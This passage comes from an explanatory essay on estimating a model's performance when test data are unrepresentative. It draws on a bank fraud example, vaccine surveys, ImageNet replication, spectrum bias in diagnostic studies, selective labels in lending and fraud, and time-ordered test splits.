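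*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) gives a method for estimating a model's error in a new population by reweighting the source data. It needs labelled cases from the source but only inputs from the deployment population. To get the weights, an analyst pools the two sets and trains a second model to predict which set each case came from. If the sets are equally large and this model gives a source payment a 75% chance of coming from the deployment set, the payment gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3. In the paper's simulation, large values of the input were harder to predict and more common in deployment. The average squared error was 22.5 on the source data and 45.8 in deployment, and the weighted estimate was also 45.8. The simulation satisfied the coverage and exchangeability conditions, and the second model had the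 correct form, so this is a best-case result.

Whether either assumption works for the bank depends on why app fraud is growing. Suppose that 80% of the payments in the database are web payments, and that 0.1% of payments are fraudulent in both channels. Half of next year's frauds could come from the app for two different reasons:

| | App's share of payments | Fraud rate, web | Fraud rate, app | True recall | Estimate under covariate shift | Estimate under label shift |
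|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers move to the app | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 75% | 75% | 84% |
| Thieves move to the app | 20% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 75% | 84% | 84% |

If customers move to the app, the bank sees the app's share of payments rise and can reweight correctly. If only thieves move, the mix of payments barely changes, so all the weights are about 1 and the estimate stays at 84%. Assuming label shift gives the wrong answer in both cases because the frauds themselves have changed. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier in the presence of concept drift* proposes a compromise, in which each class consists of several subclasses and only the subclasses' shares change. With web fraud and app fraud as subclasses, this assumption fits both rows of the table. It would still fail if app fraud itself changed. Lipton and colleagues state that the task is impossible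 without some assumption about what stays the same.

### How fine should the strata be?

Exchangeability often fails because a stratum mixes different kinds of cases, and splitting the stratum can restore it. Suppose 75% of the app frauds in the database are older scams, of which the model catches 70%, and 25% are newer ones, of which it catches 30%, which gives the 60% recall in the test. If next year's app frauds are 25% older and 75% newer, the model will catch 40% of them. A bank that stratifies only by channel will overestimate overall recall by 10 points, as before, while one that also separates the two kinds of scam, and knows their new shares, will get the correct 65%.

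Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) reproduced this problem with real data in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. They trained a model on West Virginia census records to predict whether people had jobs, leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. People who looked alike in the remaining data therefore had different chances of having a job in the two states. When Cai and colleagues added education and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

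They also showed that reweighting can help when a group is underrepresented in the sample, but not when it is missing, because there are no cases to reweight. A model trained on a sample with too many people aged 25 or under was 69% accurate on the general population, and retraining it on reweighted data raised this to 80%. When the sample contained nobody over 25, accuracy was 66%, and training on people of all ages raised it to 73%. Their diagnosis needs labelled cases from the deployment population, so a bank could use it only after deploying the model or running a pilot.

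Each additional variable used to define the strata leaves fewer frauds in each stratum. In a test set of 1,000 frauds, splitting by two channels leaves an average of 500 per stratum. Also splitting by ten countries leaves 50, adding four bands of payment size leaves 12 or 13, and adding five types of merchant leaves 2.5. Many of the resulting 400 strata would be empty, and the bank would need to know next year's share of fraud in each. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention an attempt to balance the people shown in ImageNet that could balance only one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few images. In the two-scam example above, the newer scams are 50 of the 1,000 frauds but supply more than a third of the estimate, and the margin of error is about 5 points.

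The Xbox researchers handled many small strata with a statistical model that estimates each stratum's result partly from similar strata. This reduces the noise, but to make up for the missing data, the model assumes that sparse strata resemble the others.

The bank can also leave out variables that are unrelated to the model's errors. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a variable that is related to them a "prediction error modifier". If the model catches the same share of fraud in every country, a different mix of countries has no effect on recall, and stratifying by country only wastes data. The useful variables are those across which both the model's recall and the share of fraud differ, such as the channel.

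Even well-chosen strata rarely make the source and deployment cases fully exchangeable. *Selection Bias in Nonprobability Surveys* attributes most of the selection bias in ten online surveys to a lack of exchangeability. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) suggest using observed differences to estimate how large the hidden ones might be. They analysed 680 repetitions of social-science experiments at 65 sites. Adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender and education didn't account for the differences between sites, but on a standardised scale the remaining shift was often smaller than the shift in those characteristics. Margins of error based on this pattern were reliable and much narrower than worst-case bounds.

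For the bank, that would mean allowing for more hidden change when the visible mix of payments has changed a lot. But Jin and colleagues limit their finding to cases where the differences arise from many small accidents, as when laboratories try to copy one another's experiments. Thieves choose their methods to get past the model, so fraud could change a lot while the visible mix of payments hardly changes.

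## How large are the errors when the source data are unrepresentative within each stratum?

A bank can't tell from its database alone whether the frauds in a stratum resemble next year's frauds in the same stratum. Measuring the error requires true answers from outside the data, which are rare. Survey researchers had them in 2021, when they could compare polls about vaccination with the US government's counts. Computer scientists got something close by building a second version of a well-known image test set. Medical researchers can compare a test's results on hand-picked patients with its results on patients as they arrive.

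### Three surveys and an official count

Between January and May 2021, three regular online surveys asked US adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the answers with the count of first doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
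|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| Source of respondents | Facebook users | Households with a phone number or email address on file | Panel recruited by post, with tablets for people who are offline |
| Weights | Age, gender, state and some unspecified attributes | Age, sex, state, education, race and ethnicity, household size | Age, gender, education, race, region, metropolitan status, income, and party in some waves |
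| Overestimate in mid-May | 17 points | 14 points | 4 points |

Late reports typically raise the CDC's counts by 5–6%. If the final counts were still off by 5%, the overestimates would be 14–20, 11–17 and 1–7 points. The usual 95% interval contained the official figure in 10 of 11 Axios–Ipsos waves but in almost none of the Household Pulse waves. The two large surveys also got the trend wrong, because their errors grew from a few points in January. A small sample does not by itself prevent such errors, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online polls that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the official figure.

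The weights in the table work like reweighting fraud types by their share in deployment. People with no education beyond high school made up 14% of Household Pulse respondents, and the weights raised this to 39%, their share of adults. This helped because less educated people were less often vaccinated. Judging by the survey's own vaccination rates at each level of education, it lowered the late March estimate by about 5 points.

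But in May the weighted estimate was still 14 points too high. Unless many respondents misreported, exchangeability within strata had failed, because people who answered were more often vaccinated than nonrespondents of the same age, sex, state and education.

Delphi–Facebook didn't weight by education, and people without education beyond high school made up 21% of its weighted sample. By the same rough calculation, correcting this would have lowered its March estimate, which was 11 points too high, by only about 3 points.

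Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one March wave of Axios–Ipsos answers by age and gender alone, roughly as Delphi–Facebook did. This raised the vaccination estimate by one point, making it 2 points too high, while Delphi–Facebook's estimate was 11 points too high in the same period. The Axios–Ipsos wave included 21 people who had no internet connection until Ipsos gave them tablets. Their vaccination rate was 24 points lower than that of the other respondents, and leaving them out raised the estimate by half a point.

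Bradley and colleagues suspect that political party and rural residence explain part of the remaining error. Neither of the large surveys asked about party or weighted by any area smaller than a state.

### Meng's identity

Xiao-Li Meng, one of the study's authors, had published a formula in 2018 that splits such errors into three factors:

survey average − true average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answered, and σ is the standard deviation of the answer across the population. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation, across the population, between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample, however the researcher obtained it.

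There are about 255 million US adults. Unequal weights reduced the effective sample size of the 250,000 Delphi–Facebook responses to about 170,000, so the middle factor was about 39. By mid-May about 60% of adults had received a first dose, which gives a σ of 0.49. An error of 17 points then requires a ρ of only 0.009. In a simple random sample, ρ would typically be about 1/√N, or 0.00006.

Collecting more responses reduces the error, but very slowly. If ρ stayed at 0.009, reducing the error to one percentage point would take the equivalent of 42 million equally weighted responses, about a sixth of all adults.

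The formula also gives an effective sample size that, unlike Kish's, accounts for bias. A simple random sample of m people has an expected squared error of σ²/m. Setting this equal to the Facebook survey's squared error, 0.17², gives an m of about 8, so a random sample of eight people would have been expected to do about as well as the survey's 250,000 Facebook users. Bradley and colleagues' estimate for April was below 10. The errors in the table imply effective sample sizes of about 12 for the Household Pulse and about 140 for Axios–Ipsos.

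The relevant N is the size of the population at the stage where selection goes wrong. About half the panel members whom Ipsos invites respond, so 1,000 responses come from about 2,000 invitations. If the panel itself is representative, N is 2,000 and the middle factor is 1. A ρ of 0.009 would then cause an error of less than half a percentage point. A high response rate from a representative list is therefore much more useful than a large number of volunteers.

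Nobody can use the formula to predict an error in advance, because calculating ρ requires knowing the true average. Bradley and colleagues calculated ρ from the total error, so it also includes any effect of misreporting or question wording. For example, Axios–Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had been vaccinated, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Bradley and colleagues could check only vaccination, the one answer with an official count.

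The same algebra applies inside each stratum. If Wₖ is the stratum's true share of the population, the error left after reweighting is

Σ Wₖ × ρₖ × √((Nₖ − nₖ)/nₖ) × σₖ

Reweighting corrects each stratum's share but doesn't change any ρₖ. Suppose thieves commit 100,000 app frauds, 2,000 of them reach the bank's database, and the model would catch 60% of the full 100,000. The middle factor is 7. If the correlation between a fraud being in the database and the model catching it is 0.03, which is far too weak for anyone to notice, recall on the database's app frauds will be about 70%.

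### Building ImageNet twice

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne", and for years it was the standard test for image classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to reproduce its test images. They collected new photographs from the same website, Flickr, from a similar period, and gave paid workers nearly the same instructions that the original team had used. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who agreed that it showed the class is its selection frequency.

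They then built three test sets from this pool, each with exactly ten images per class, and ran dozens of existing models on them.

| How they chose the ten images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the selection frequencies of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from images with a selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
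| The ten with the highest selection frequency | 93% | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average selection frequency of 71% when the same workers judged them. With 10,000 images, the margin of error on a model's accuracy is at most about one point, so chance can't explain these differences. Neither can the mix of classes, because the classes are equally common in the original and all three new sets. The differences come entirely from which images the researchers chose for each class, such as which pictures they used for goldfish. They reach about 14 points, as much as the gap between the best and worst neural networks tested, excluding AlexNet, the oldest, and a few models designed to match it.

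Recht and colleagues concluded that the models lost accuracy because the new images were slightly harder. If the cause had been researchers' years of tuning models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. They lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the new images in the first version were harder because of how they had been matched to the originals on selection frequency. A selection frequency based on ten workers is a noisy measurement. The original team had already filtered its images for quality, while the new pool contained many poor ones, so a high measurement in the new pool was more often due to luck. Similarly, if fair coins are flipped ten times each and only those that land heads every time are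 kept, their results match those of trick coins that always land heads, even though the coins are still fair.

In a simple version of their theory with ten workers per image, about 70% of the "matched" set has the intended distribution of quality, and the remaining 30% is like the unfiltered pool. They then asked 40 workers to judge each image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured a slightly higher average for the new set.

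Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the new images to have the same selection frequencies as the originals. When they used the 40-worker measurements directly, this reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Two methods of correcting for the remaining noise reduced it further, to 4.6 and 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The lowest figure depends on a statistical model of how selection frequencies are distributed. However, they did not model differences between individual workers, which might explain some of the remaining gap.

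Other papers propose causes for the drop within classes. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of it to the new set having more images with several valid labels, only one of which is scored as correct. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) conjectures that some of it comes from the new set's photographs taken between 2012 and 2014, later than any in the original.

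The dispute matters to the bank because matching on a noisy variable leaves part of the bias in place. The bank might match its test set to deployment using an analyst's rating of how well disguised each fraud is. If one hurried analyst rates each fraud, frauds with the same rating from two sources can still differ systematically.

The accuracy scores are out of date, since the best model in 2019 got 83% on the original images and image models have improved greatly since. The experiment is still good evidence about sampling, because it tested the same models on both sets and only the images changed. The gap persists in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), where 36 classifiers averaged 79% on the original validation images and 72% on the matched set.

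### Clear cases and healthy controls

Researchers evaluating a diagnostic test often recruit one group of people who certainly have the disease and another who are certainly healthy. This case-control design produces an enriched test set with two strata. The recall and false-positive rate measured on it should carry over to ordinary patients if the people in each stratum are typical, but they usually aren't. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy". This spectrum bias makes the test look better than it is at both finding disease and ruling it out.

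A 1999 review of 184 studies by Lijmer and colleagues found that case-control designs inflated the diagnostic odds ratio about threefold compared with studies that recruited one group of patients and tested them all. This ratio is the odds that the test flags a sick person multiplied by the odds that it clears a healthy one. Tripling it changes recall and the false-positive rate by only a few percentage points in a test with a true recall of 80% and a true false-positive rate of 10%, which has a ratio of 4 × 9 = 36. If the exaggeration is split evenly between the two odds, recall appears to be 87% and the false-positive rate 6%. If 1% of the people tested have the disease, precision appears to be 13% when it is really 7.5%.

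The analyst who filled the bank's test set with the best-documented frauds measured a recall of 95% instead of 80%. Suppose the analyst also makes the legitimate stratum unrepresentative by taking payments from the bank's longest-standing customers, on whom the false-positive rate is 0.3% instead of 1%. If 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the prevalence formula would then give a precision of 24%, when the true figure is about 7%.

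Leaving out doubtful cases has a similar effect. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of heart scans, some of which were too unclear to read. Counting the unclear scans as errors gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, while other ways of handling them, such as dropping them, gave 0.96 to 0.99.

### Recent evidence on medical AI

Reviews from 2026 identify spectrum bias as a risk in medical AI but report effects of very different sizes. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and warns that enriched or vendor-assembled datasets may overstate accuracy, but it gives no combined estimate of how much.

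*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* compares 11 studies of selected patients with 11 studies of unselected patients. AI systems found 89% of fractures in the selected patients and 85% in the unselected patients, with false-positive rates of 7% and 8%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, since the 95% intervals for recall are 80% to 94% and 77% to 90%.

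The gap is much larger in *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction*, a meta-analysis of AI systems that detect heart attacks from electrical recordings of the heart. Recall was 92% in studies that used existing records and 66% in studies that followed new patients. Spectrum bias may not account for all 26 points, because the two groups of studies also differed in their AI systems and hospitals, and not every study of existing records uses a case-control design.

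*Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a meta-analysis of a genetic test, provides a counterexample from outside AI. It repeated its calculation without four studies that had recruited separate control groups, and the overall result didn't materially change. However, only five studies remained, and the 95% interval for recall ran from 59% to 92%, so the analysis could have missed a fairly large bias.

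Xie, Puttock and colleagues (2026), in *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations*, used both designs on patients from the same Californian health system, with the same type of model, which removed many of the other explanations that comparisons between studies leave open. The cohort version picked one past visit for each of 199,010 people with mild asthma, and the model predicted whether an attack would follow within a year. About 6.5% had one. The case-control version used visits that were followed by an attack and a random sample of visits that were not, and 22% of the visits in it were followed by an attack. The area under the ROC curve was 0.85 for the case-control version and 0.70 for the cohort version.

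Adjusting for prevalence would not have closed the gap. The case-control model flagged the riskiest fifth, and 64% of them went on to have an attack. The prevalence formula converts this precision to 31% for a population where 6.5% have attacks. But the cohort model's precision was only 14% when it flagged a fifth of patients and 18% when it flagged a tenth.

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to timing. In the case-control version, the model saw each patient's records up to the date of the attack, or up to a matching date for patients without one. In use, nobody knows the date of an attack in advance, so the model would have to work from records that might be months older. The problem is when the researchers observed the cases, not which cases they chose, so it isn't quite spectrum bias. But it also made the attacks in the test set easier to predict than attacks are in practice,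 and no weighting of the two classes would have revealed this.

### When a case-control test set is defensible

Enrichment doesn't itself cause these errors. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, repeatedly drew enriched samples from 1,295 consecutive patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, using one to four controls for every patient who had a clot. The precision of a common blood test was 30% in the full group and, in the median sample, 30% at every ratio. Doctors had also suspected clots in the controls, so they were as hard to tell apart from the patients with clots as they would be in practice. Using healthy volunteers as controls at the same ratios would probably have made the test look better.

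This supports the main defence of case-control test sets, that for a rare disease there may be no practical alternative. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* argues that a consecutive series of screening patients with enough cancers in it would be too large for many clinics to store and process. In that study, an enriched dataset gave results statistically similar to those of a full cohort after the healthy women were weighted back up to their real share. The study adds the condition that data collection must be stringent. This matters because weighting corrects only the ratio of cancers to healthy women, and careful collection is still needed to make sure the data include small, early cancers and confusing but harmless scans.

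The design is also reasonable early on, when researchers only want to know whether a test is worth pursuing. Pavlou and colleagues note that it remains the usual first step for AI systems because it is convenient and makes it easier to establish who has the disease. A model that can't separate obvious cancers from healthy tissue will almost certainly fail on harder cases, so a cheap study is enough to reject it. A good result is much weaker evidence that the model works, because it may have learned to recognise only the obvious cases.

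## Why are fraud and credit data biased before anyone samples them?

A bank's existing fraud controls determine which payments ever get a reliable label. Its database can therefore be as skewed as a test set that researchers filled with clear cases, even if nobody chose which payments to include.

### Which payments get a label

When a payment arrives, the bank's current system gives it a fraud score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. No money moves, so nobody disputes the payment later, and the bank doesn't find out whether the cardholder or a thief was trying to pay. If the score is lower, the payment goes through. An investigator may contact the cardholder about it, but usually the bank waits. If the cardholder notices a payment they didn't make and disputes it, perhaps weeks later, the bank records a fraud. Otherwise it records a legitimate payment.

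Lenders have the same problem of selective labels when they refuse a loan, because they can't see whether the applicant would have repaid it. After some other kinds of rejection, the outcome can still be observed. Kamat (2026) points out in *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* that a trading program that decides against buying a crypto token can still look up its price afterwards.

Investigators can't check enough transactions to fill the gap. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) uses data from the payments company Worldline, where investigators could check only about 100 cards a day, while there were roughly 200,000 transactions a day. They checked the riskiest cards. Over 15 days, about 62% of the cards with a score above 0.99 were fraudulent, compared with 0.13% of all cards, so the investigated cards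 were not representative of the rest.

Suppose the bank's old system blocks the 10,000 riskiest of a month's 1,000,000 payments. Of these, 800 are frauds, and another 198 frauds get through. The bank then knows the outcomes of only the other 990,000 payments, where the fraud rate is 0.02% instead of the 0.1% among all payments. A perfectly stratified 20% test set from this data has 198,000 payments and about 40 frauds, all of which the old system missed.

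The bank tests a new model that would catch 90% of the frauds the old system blocks and 30% of the frauds it misses. The new model's true recall is 78%, close to the old system's 80%. On the test set, however, the new model's recall is 30% and the old system's is zero.

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes a fraud model at the payments company Stripe that did well in validation and went into production. A year later, Stripe trained a model with the same algorithm and features on the same amount of new data, and it did much worse in both validation and production. Manapat's explanation was that the first model had been blocking payments all year, so the new data no longer showed what fraud looks like when nobody blocks it. People often assume instead that the fraudsters have adapted.

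If the bank counted every blocked payment as a fraud, it could mislabel many legitimate payments. According to a Stripe engineer in *How we built it*, about 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, and Stripe wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. A million payments would then include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 wrongly blocked legitimate payments. Even if the system caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

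### Loans granted at random

Measuring this bias requires outcomes for people the system would have turned away. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such outcomes from Monedo, an online lender that granted 1,967 small loans in Spain without scoring the applicants. About 66% of these borrowers defaulted, meaning they fell behind for at least three consecutive months, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted after scoring. Monedo usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, so these figures imply that 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted.

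Kozodoi and colleagues first simulated a lender, so they knew every outcome. In each of 500 rounds, 100 people applied, of whom about 70 would default. The lender accepted the 15 who looked safest, saw whether they repaid, and retrained its model on everyone it had accepted so far. The main metric was the share of defaulters among the applicants the model scored as safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

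This share was 1.4% when measured on accepted applicants and 21% on a sample of the whole population. The accepted applicants were already the safest-looking 15%, so in the first test the model was selecting the safest applicants from that group. No model could have achieved 1.4% on the whole population, because only 30% of applicants would repay. A lender that accepts 40% must therefore accept some defaulters, and even a perfect model would average about 7%.

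The Monedo study trained models on accepted applicants, estimated the models' performance in several ways, and compared the estimates with performance on the 1,967 random loans. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of each estimate. The partial AUC covers only the part of the ROC curve where the model catches at least 80% of defaulters.

| Method | AUC | Brier score | Partial AUC | Defaulters among the safest |
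|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | .1234 | .0306 | .0983 | .0356 |
| Reweight accepted applicants | .1277 | .0348 | .0826 | .0315 |
| Bayesian method | .0111 | .0073 | .0351 | .0130 |

The true AUC was about 0.80, so an error of 0.12 could make a good model look mediocre or nearly perfect. Reweighting was slightly worse than doing nothing on the first two metrics and slightly better on the other two.

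### Why reweighting failed

Reweighting gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the people missing from the data. Kozodoi and colleagues don't diagnose why it helped so little here, but they describe general weaknesses that probably apply. Some kinds of applicant appear only among those rejected, so no accepted applicants can be reweighted to represent them. The weights are also hard to estimate from so many variables (1,549, even after they removed closely correlated ones). To keep the weights stable, the researchers grouped applicants with a decision tree and limited the weights to between 0.05 and 20. That limit also restricts how much a few risky accepted applicants can represent many rejected ones.

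Reweighting also fails if past decisions depended on something outside the data. For example, staff may turn down an applicant with a good score because of a court judgment missing from the data. Accepted and refused applicants with the same recorded details then have different chances of defaulting, so exchangeability within strata fails too. This was probably a smaller problem at Monedo, which had automated its approvals.

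According to the paper's appendix, the chosen weight for each group was the number of accepted applicants divided by the number in the reference sample, which is the reverse of the usual ratio. If this description is correct, the weights favoured the kinds of applicant that were already too common, and the result is weak evidence against reweighting in general.

### Guessing the missing outcomes

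The Bayesian method keeps refused applicants in the test set and simulates their outcomes. The lender's existing model gives each refused applicant a probability of default. The method then draws an outcome at random using that probability, so an applicant with a 70% probability defaults in about 70% of draws. It combines these simulated outcomes with the observed outcomes of accepted applicants and calculates the AUC or any other metric. It repeats the draw and the calculation until the average result stops changing.

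The test set now includes every kind of applicant, but the estimate depends on the assumed probabilities. The lender must also have kept data on the people it refused, and the test set needs the same ratio of accepted to refused applicants as the population. In the simulations, the method worked better than ignoring refused applicants, even when Kozodoi and colleagues deliberately corrupted the probabilities. The typical error in the share of defaulters fell from .2010 to .0929, which is still about 9 percentage points.

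The Bayesian method is also partly circular, since its probabilities come from a model that learned from accepted applicants. If the bank's old system wrongly gives honest customers from one country a 70% chance of being thieves and blocks them all, the method will treat about 70% of their payments as frauds. It will then score a new model higher for blocking the same customers, and the calculation cannot reveal the mistake.

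Lenders also guess missing outcomes when they train models, a practice called reject inference. Its benefits seem modest. On the random loans, a model trained only on accepted applicants had an AUC of .798. Labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter gave .668, and the best method, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed themselves and which labels only some refused applicants, gave .817. In the simulations, labelling all refused applicants made the training data almost exactly match the population, but it usually gave worse models than labelling 3% to 9% of them, because so many guessed labels were wrong.

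By one estimate, better evaluation is worth $29 to a lender on an average loan of $375, while better training is worth $3, if the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. The $29 comes from choosing a more profitable acceptance rate.

### When the bias feeds on itself

Retraining on accepted cases can make the bias worse over time. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example. Suppose 90% of applicants are of type A, 10% are of type B, and all of them would repay. A model that starts with a slight preference for B accepts only B. Those applicants all repay, so retraining strengthens the preference as far as the model allows, and the lender never sees a type A applicant repay. A model trained on everyone would have no preference for B, so the retrained model ends up as far from it as possible, even though the applicants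 never changed.

They also simulated a lender that retrained its model 400 times. Adding data from earlier rounds hardly helped, because the earlier models had also refused the risky-looking applicants. Their method did much better by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, and planning for the worst case consistent with that assumption. But the lender has to know how quickly those chances can change as applicants become less alike, and data on only the applicants it chose to accept can't reveal this. An estimate from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants was almost twice the true value, yet using it increased the model's loss by only 0.001. The experiments concern training and use simulated loans, but they suggest that even a small random sample is very useful.

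### Letting some blocked payments through

Stripe created such a sample on purpose. Manapat explained that the company could let through a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked, then wait to see which ones cardholders disputed. Each released payment had a 1 in 20 chance of being in the data, so inverse-probability weighting gives it a weight of 20. Payments the system would have allowed anyway get a weight of 1.

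His invented example has a million payments, of which 100,000 score above the blocking threshold. Stripe releases 5,000 of these, and 4,000 are fraudulent, so the precision of blocking is 80%. Because Stripe released 1 in 20, the 4,000 frauds represent 80,000 above the threshold. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold and went through, so recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Stripe can use the same records to test any number of new models and thresholds, because they include outcomes for every kind of payment.

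Releasing a flat 5% of blocked payments gives one just above the threshold the same chance of release as one that is almost certainly fraudulent. Stripe therefore replaced the flat rate with a probability that falls as the score rises, so that most of the released payments come from the range where the model is least certain. At the highest scores, it might release 1 payment in 1,000 or 10,000.

The falling rate improves some estimates and worsens others. Suppose the bank's 800 blocked frauds are spread over three score ranges:

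| Score range | Frauds blocked | Released at a flat 5% | Falling release rate | Released at falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 300 | 15 | 10% | 30 |
| Middle | 300 | 15 | 2% | 6 |
| Highest | 200 | 10 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Total | 800 | 40 | | 37 |

The flat and falling rates let through almost the same number of frauds. The falling rate gives a more precise estimate of the frauds just above the threshold, with a standard error of 52 instead of 75, so it is better for deciding whether to move the threshold. But its estimate of all blocked frauds is less precise, with a standard error of 239 instead of 123. If 198 frauds got past the system, the 95% range for its recall is about 74% to 84% with the flat rate and 63% to 87% with the falling rate. A bank that mainly wants to know its recall should keep the rate fairly flat.

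A steep curve also makes the results unstable. At a release rate of 1 in 10,000, a single released fraud counts as 10,000, about ten times as many as the bank sees in a month. When Stripe first calculated precision and recall over a rolling 90 days, the figures jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the period. Before such a payment appears, the estimate can look stable and still be wrong, because the sample contains nothing from the highest range. Error bars from resampling won't show this, since resampling only reuses payments already in the sample. A minimum release rate helps, since with a minimum of 1%, no payment counts for more than 100.

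A thief whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row, so Manapat recommends releasing or blocking all payments in a session together. Grouped splitting similarly keeps one customer's payments on the same side of the train/test split.

The main cost is the fraud itself. The bank in the table would knowingly let through about 40 frauds a month, and Manapat suggests treating this as a budget, such as $10,000 a month. With the flat rate, the bank would also stop blocking about 460 legitimate payments a month. The cost is higher for lenders, since roughly 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random loans went bad.

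Random investigations cost less but find much less fraud. When Carcillo and colleagues gave 5 of the 100 daily checks to randomly chosen transactions, the system detected significantly less fraud than when investigators checked only the riskiest ones. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, five random checks a day would find about four frauds a year, far too few to estimate recall.

### Splitting by time

Even with complete labels, a random split of past payments is an unrealistic test, because a fraud model always scores payments made after the ones it was trained on. If a new scam appears in March, a random split puts some of the March cases in the training data, which helps the model recognise the rest in the test set. The bank won't have examples of next year's scams to train on. A time-ordered split trains the model on earlier payments and tests it on later ones.

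The test set then has whatever share of fraud occurred in the test period. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, split two public datasets this way, and the counts show how much the share can move:

| Dataset | Earliest part | Middle part | Latest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments over six months (IEEE-CIS) | 2.8% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| European card payments over two days | 0.31% | 0.14% | 0.15% |

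The second dataset is the one with 492 frauds. Its first two parts each cover 12 hours and have similar numbers of frauds (146 and 135), but the second part has twice as many payments. The difference may simply be between night and day, while the six-month changes are harder to dismiss.

A random split of the online payments, stratified by label, would have 3.5% fraud in every part, which hides how the fraud rate changes over time. That change affects precision, so a model with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have 70% precision at the earliest fraud rate and 78% at the middle one.

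Stratifying the whole dataset conflicts with splitting it by time, because giving the training and test sets equal shares of fraud means moving payments across the time boundary. The analyst can avoid this by splitting by time first and stratifying only within the test period. For example, the test set could include every fraud from that period and a random sample of the legitimate payments, with precision calculated for the fraud rate the bank expects.

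The bank must still choose how long the test period should be. Measuring recall to within 5 points takes about 246 frauds, which is roughly five weeks of data for a bank that records 200 a month. A longer period gives a smaller margin of error, but it leaves fewer recent payments for training and averages over changes in the thieves' methods that the bank would want to see. Testing on several consecutive periods, each time training on everything before the test period, shows whether recall is falling, but each period's result is noisier.

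### Outcomes that arrive late

The most recent payments make the most realistic test, but they have the least reliable labels. Suppose a bank tests a model on last month's 1,000,000 payments, which include 1,000 frauds, and cardholders have disputed only 400 of them so far. The other 600 are labeled legitimate. If the model has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 10,790 payments, of which 800 are frauds. Its true precision is 7.4%, but the bank will measure 3.0%, because it counts 480 of the frauds the model caught as false alarms. Measured recall is still 80% if the disputed frauds are typical, but they may not be, since people probably notice large, strange payments first.

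Stripe waited 60 days for payment labels to come in. In Manapat's example, a model that goes into production at the end of December trains on payments from January to September and is tested on those from October. The labels are mostly complete by then, but the test can't include any scam that first appeared in November or December.

Dropping the cases whose outcomes aren't known yet creates a different bias. If a lender makes 12-month loans and tests its model only on loans from the last six months that already have a final outcome, nearly all of them will be defaults, because most borrowers who will repay in full haven't finished yet.

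Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026), in *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning*, found a milder version of this problem in a dataset of 42,112 finished clinical trials. They first planned to split the trials by start date, but long trials that had started recently were still running and so were missing from the data. The latest part of the dataset therefore contained too many short trials, which also tend to be small. Sorting by completion date reduced the difference between the training and test sets. The equivalent for a lender is to include only loans whose full repayment term has passed, whether or not the borrower defaulted earlier.

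### How old can the evidence be?

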